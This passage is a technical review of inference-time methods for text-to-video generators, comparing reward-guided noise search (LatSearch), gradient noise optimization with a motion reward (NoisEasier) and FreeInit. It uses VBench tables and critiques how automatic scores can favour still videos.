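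4. After step 20, finish only the candidate with the highest total probability so far.

The random draws in step 3 can keep a candidate that the reward model underrates. If all six candidates had equal scores, about four would remain after the first round. The whole search would then take about as long as 2.5 full runs, close to the measured 2.36.

The reward model was trained on 5,000 videos made from 1,000 prompts. A partial latent has no score, so its training target is the finished video's score multiplied by the similarity between the partial and final latents. The model ordered 75–76% of test pairs correctly at the three steps that the search uses. With only about five videos per prompt, most of these pairs must be videos for different prompts. Choosing the starting noise requires comparing different seeds for the same prompt, and the model could be less accurate at that.

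The table shows results on VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark that averages scores for creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. Best-of-4 chose the best of four videos using VideoReward, a reward model for finished videos.

| Method on Wan2.1-1.3B | Average score | Change | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 51.90 | – | 1 |
| FreeInit | 49.82 | −2.08 | 4.00 |
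| FreqPrior | 50.37 | −1.53 | 1.85 |
| Best-of-4 | 52.80 | +0.90 | 3.67 |
| LatSearch | 53.84 | +1.94 | 2.36 |
| EvoSearch, different sampler | 55.01 | +3.11 | 10.15 |
| LatSearch, different sampler | 55.25 | +3.35 | 2.13 |

The headline gain of 3.35 points for 2.13 times the compute overstates the benefit of LatSearch. Part of the gain may come from the DPM-Solver++ sampler used in the last two rows, since Zhao and colleagues report no single-video score with that sampler. With the same sampler as the baseline, LatSearch gained 1.94 points.

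Multi-view consistency, one of four physics tests, also has a large effect on the average. It rose from 35.3 to 67.9 with LatSearch and DPM-Solver++, which alone adds 1.6 points to the average, about half the gain. With FreeInit, it fell to 13.5. Without that drop and another in diversity, FreeInit's average would have been almost unchanged.

LatSearch's gain depended surprisingly strongly on when it scored the candidates. The gain was 0.27 points with scoring at steps 10 and 15, 1.94 with step 20 added, and 0.44 with steps 25 and 30 added as well. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain in the first case to too little information and in the last to accumulated errors. Chance may also contribute, because they used one random seed and give no error bars for the scores. The main result uses the best schedule from this test, which probably inflates the gain somewhat.

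The evidence for early scoring is clearer when methods are compared with equal numbers of candidates. With four candidates and the same sampler, LatSearch gained 0.91 points and best-of-4 gained 0.90, but LatSearch took less than half the time. In a study of 40 video pairs, people preferred the motion quality of LatSearch to that of the plain generator in 75% of comparisons.

### Gradient optimization with a motion reward

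ReNO made gradient optimization practical for images by using one-step generators. *NoisEasier* (Pu and Kong, 2026) does the same for video with generators distilled to about four steps. These generators add fresh noise between steps, and NoisEasier optimizes this added noise along with the starting noise for 25 updates.

Four rewards guide the updates. HPSv2 and ImageReward score individual frames, and ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, compares short clips with the prompt. The fourth reward measures motion:

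tanh(average of |Fₜ − f̄ₜ|) + 0.5 · [1 − tanh(average of |Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ|)]

Fₜ is the optical flow, estimated by the RAFT network, and records how far each pixel moves between frame t and the next. Subtracting the average movement f̄ₜ removes simple camera shifts, so the first term rewards movement within the scene. The second term favours smooth motion over sudden changes. A completely still video scores 0 on the first term and 0.5 on the second, out of a maximum total of 1.5.

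#### Calibration against wrong captions

Reward models often recognize the words in a prompt but miss how they fit together. For each prompt, GPT-4o therefore writes eight captions with one detail changed, such as "a red car" instead of "a blue car". If r is the score for the correct caption and rⱼ the score for wrong caption j, the calibrated reward is

r − τ · log Σⱼ exp((rⱼ − r + m) / τ)

where τ and m are small constants. With a single wrong caption, this simplifies to 2r − r₁ − m. Raising both scores by 0.01 then adds only 0.01, while raising only the correct caption's score adds 0.02. The optimizer gains more by making the car clearly blue than by improving the picture in ways that suit both captions.

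Pu and Kong use the calibration for HPSv2 and ViCLIP. On T2V-Turbo (MS), a distilled version of ModelScope, it slightly raised VBench's colour score, from 93.3 to 94.4, and its spatial score, from 48.0 to 48.9.

#### Results against simpler methods

The complete method, which optimizes all the noise, raised T2V-Turbo (MS)'s score for showing multiple objects from 54.5 to 76.6. Optimizing only the starting noise raised it to 72.6, so most of the gain came from the starting noise. But for spatial relations, optimizing only the starting noise lowered the score from 46.6 to 44.1, while the complete method raised it to 48.9. The additional draws increased running time by less than 1%.

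Given the same time, best-of-n scored higher than NoisEasier for multiple objects (80.1 to 76.6) and Dynamic Degree (79.4 to 71.4). NoisEasier was better at colours (94.4 to 91.4) and slightly better at spatial relations. Pu and Kong suggest that the initial noise largely determines complex layouts and strong motion, which favours trying many seeds.

On the related generator T2V-Turbo (VC2), workers preferred NoisEasier's video to the plain generator's in 61% of comparisons over 70 prompts. NoisEasier still failed on exact counts and on gradual changes, such as an ice cube melting into water. Optimization took 45 seconds and 23 GB of memory on T2V-Turbo (MS). On AnimateLCM it took 178 seconds and 41 GB, compared with 2.5 seconds to generate an ordinary video.

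### Do automatic scores reward still videos?

A method can raise a video's consistency score by removing motion, because a frozen picture has perfect similarity between frames. In Wu and colleagues' test of FreeInit's filter on AnimateDiff, doubling the cut-off frequency from 0.25 to 0.5 raised frame similarity from 92.1 to 93.9. It also cut Dynamic Degree, which measures motion, from 75.2 to 39.1, about half the level of real videos. Motion smoothness rose from 96.8 to 98.7, so two of the three scores were better for the stiller videos.

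Image reward models can have the same effect. Pu and Kong optimized T2V-Turbo (MS) for each reward separately:

| Reward | Multiple objects | Overall consistency with prompt | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 27.4 | 70.8 |
| HPSv2 | 64.7 | 27.9 | 54.7 |
| ImageReward | 73.8 | 28.2 | 61.1 |
| ViCLIP | 68.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 |
| Motion | 47.7 | 26.1 | 85.6 |
| All four, calibrated | 76.6 | 32.1 | 71.4 |

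HPSv2 improved the objects but reduced motion the most. Even ViCLIP, which processes several frames at once, reduced motion. The motion reward increased motion but made the videos follow their prompts less closely. Using all four rewards together kept motion close to its original level while improving the other two scores.

Dynamic Degree isn't an independent test of NoisEasier, because both rely on RAFT. It gives each video a pass or a fail, so a small change in motion can flip the result, and it doesn't measure whether the motion suits the prompt. Reporting consistency and motion together makes a frozen video easier to detect, but judging whether movement looks natural still requires people or a more capable video verifier.

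### Results on newer generators

FreeInit's clearest gains were on generators released in 2023. On Wan2.1, released in 2025, both FreeInit and FreqPrior lowered the average score, probably because Wan2.1 is a flow model, so its training noise should contain no trace of a video for these methods to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the lack of a verifier, and no experiment has tested which explanation is right. FreeInit still raised some consistency scores on Wan2.1, including the score for preserving a person's identity (68.4 to 75.2). Bai and colleagues tested FastInit only on AnimateDiff and ModelScope, so its value for flow models is unknown.

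Search is better supported on these generators, although its gains vary. LatSearch added 1.03 points on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, about half its gain on the smaller version. It added 2.08 and 3.01 points on two sizes of CogVideoX, but only 0.80 on the small Wan2.1 at the higher resolution of 720p.

NoisEasier also improved scores on two newer distilled generators. On FastWan 2.1, the score for multiple objects rose from 58.4 to 68.1, and on LTX-Video, the score for actions rose from 0.36 to 0.42. Pu and Kong don't report Dynamic Degree for either. The method is still impractical for large generators with many steps. The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 takes about 56 minutes to generate a five-second video on one A100, so 25 updates would take almost a day even without the backward passes.
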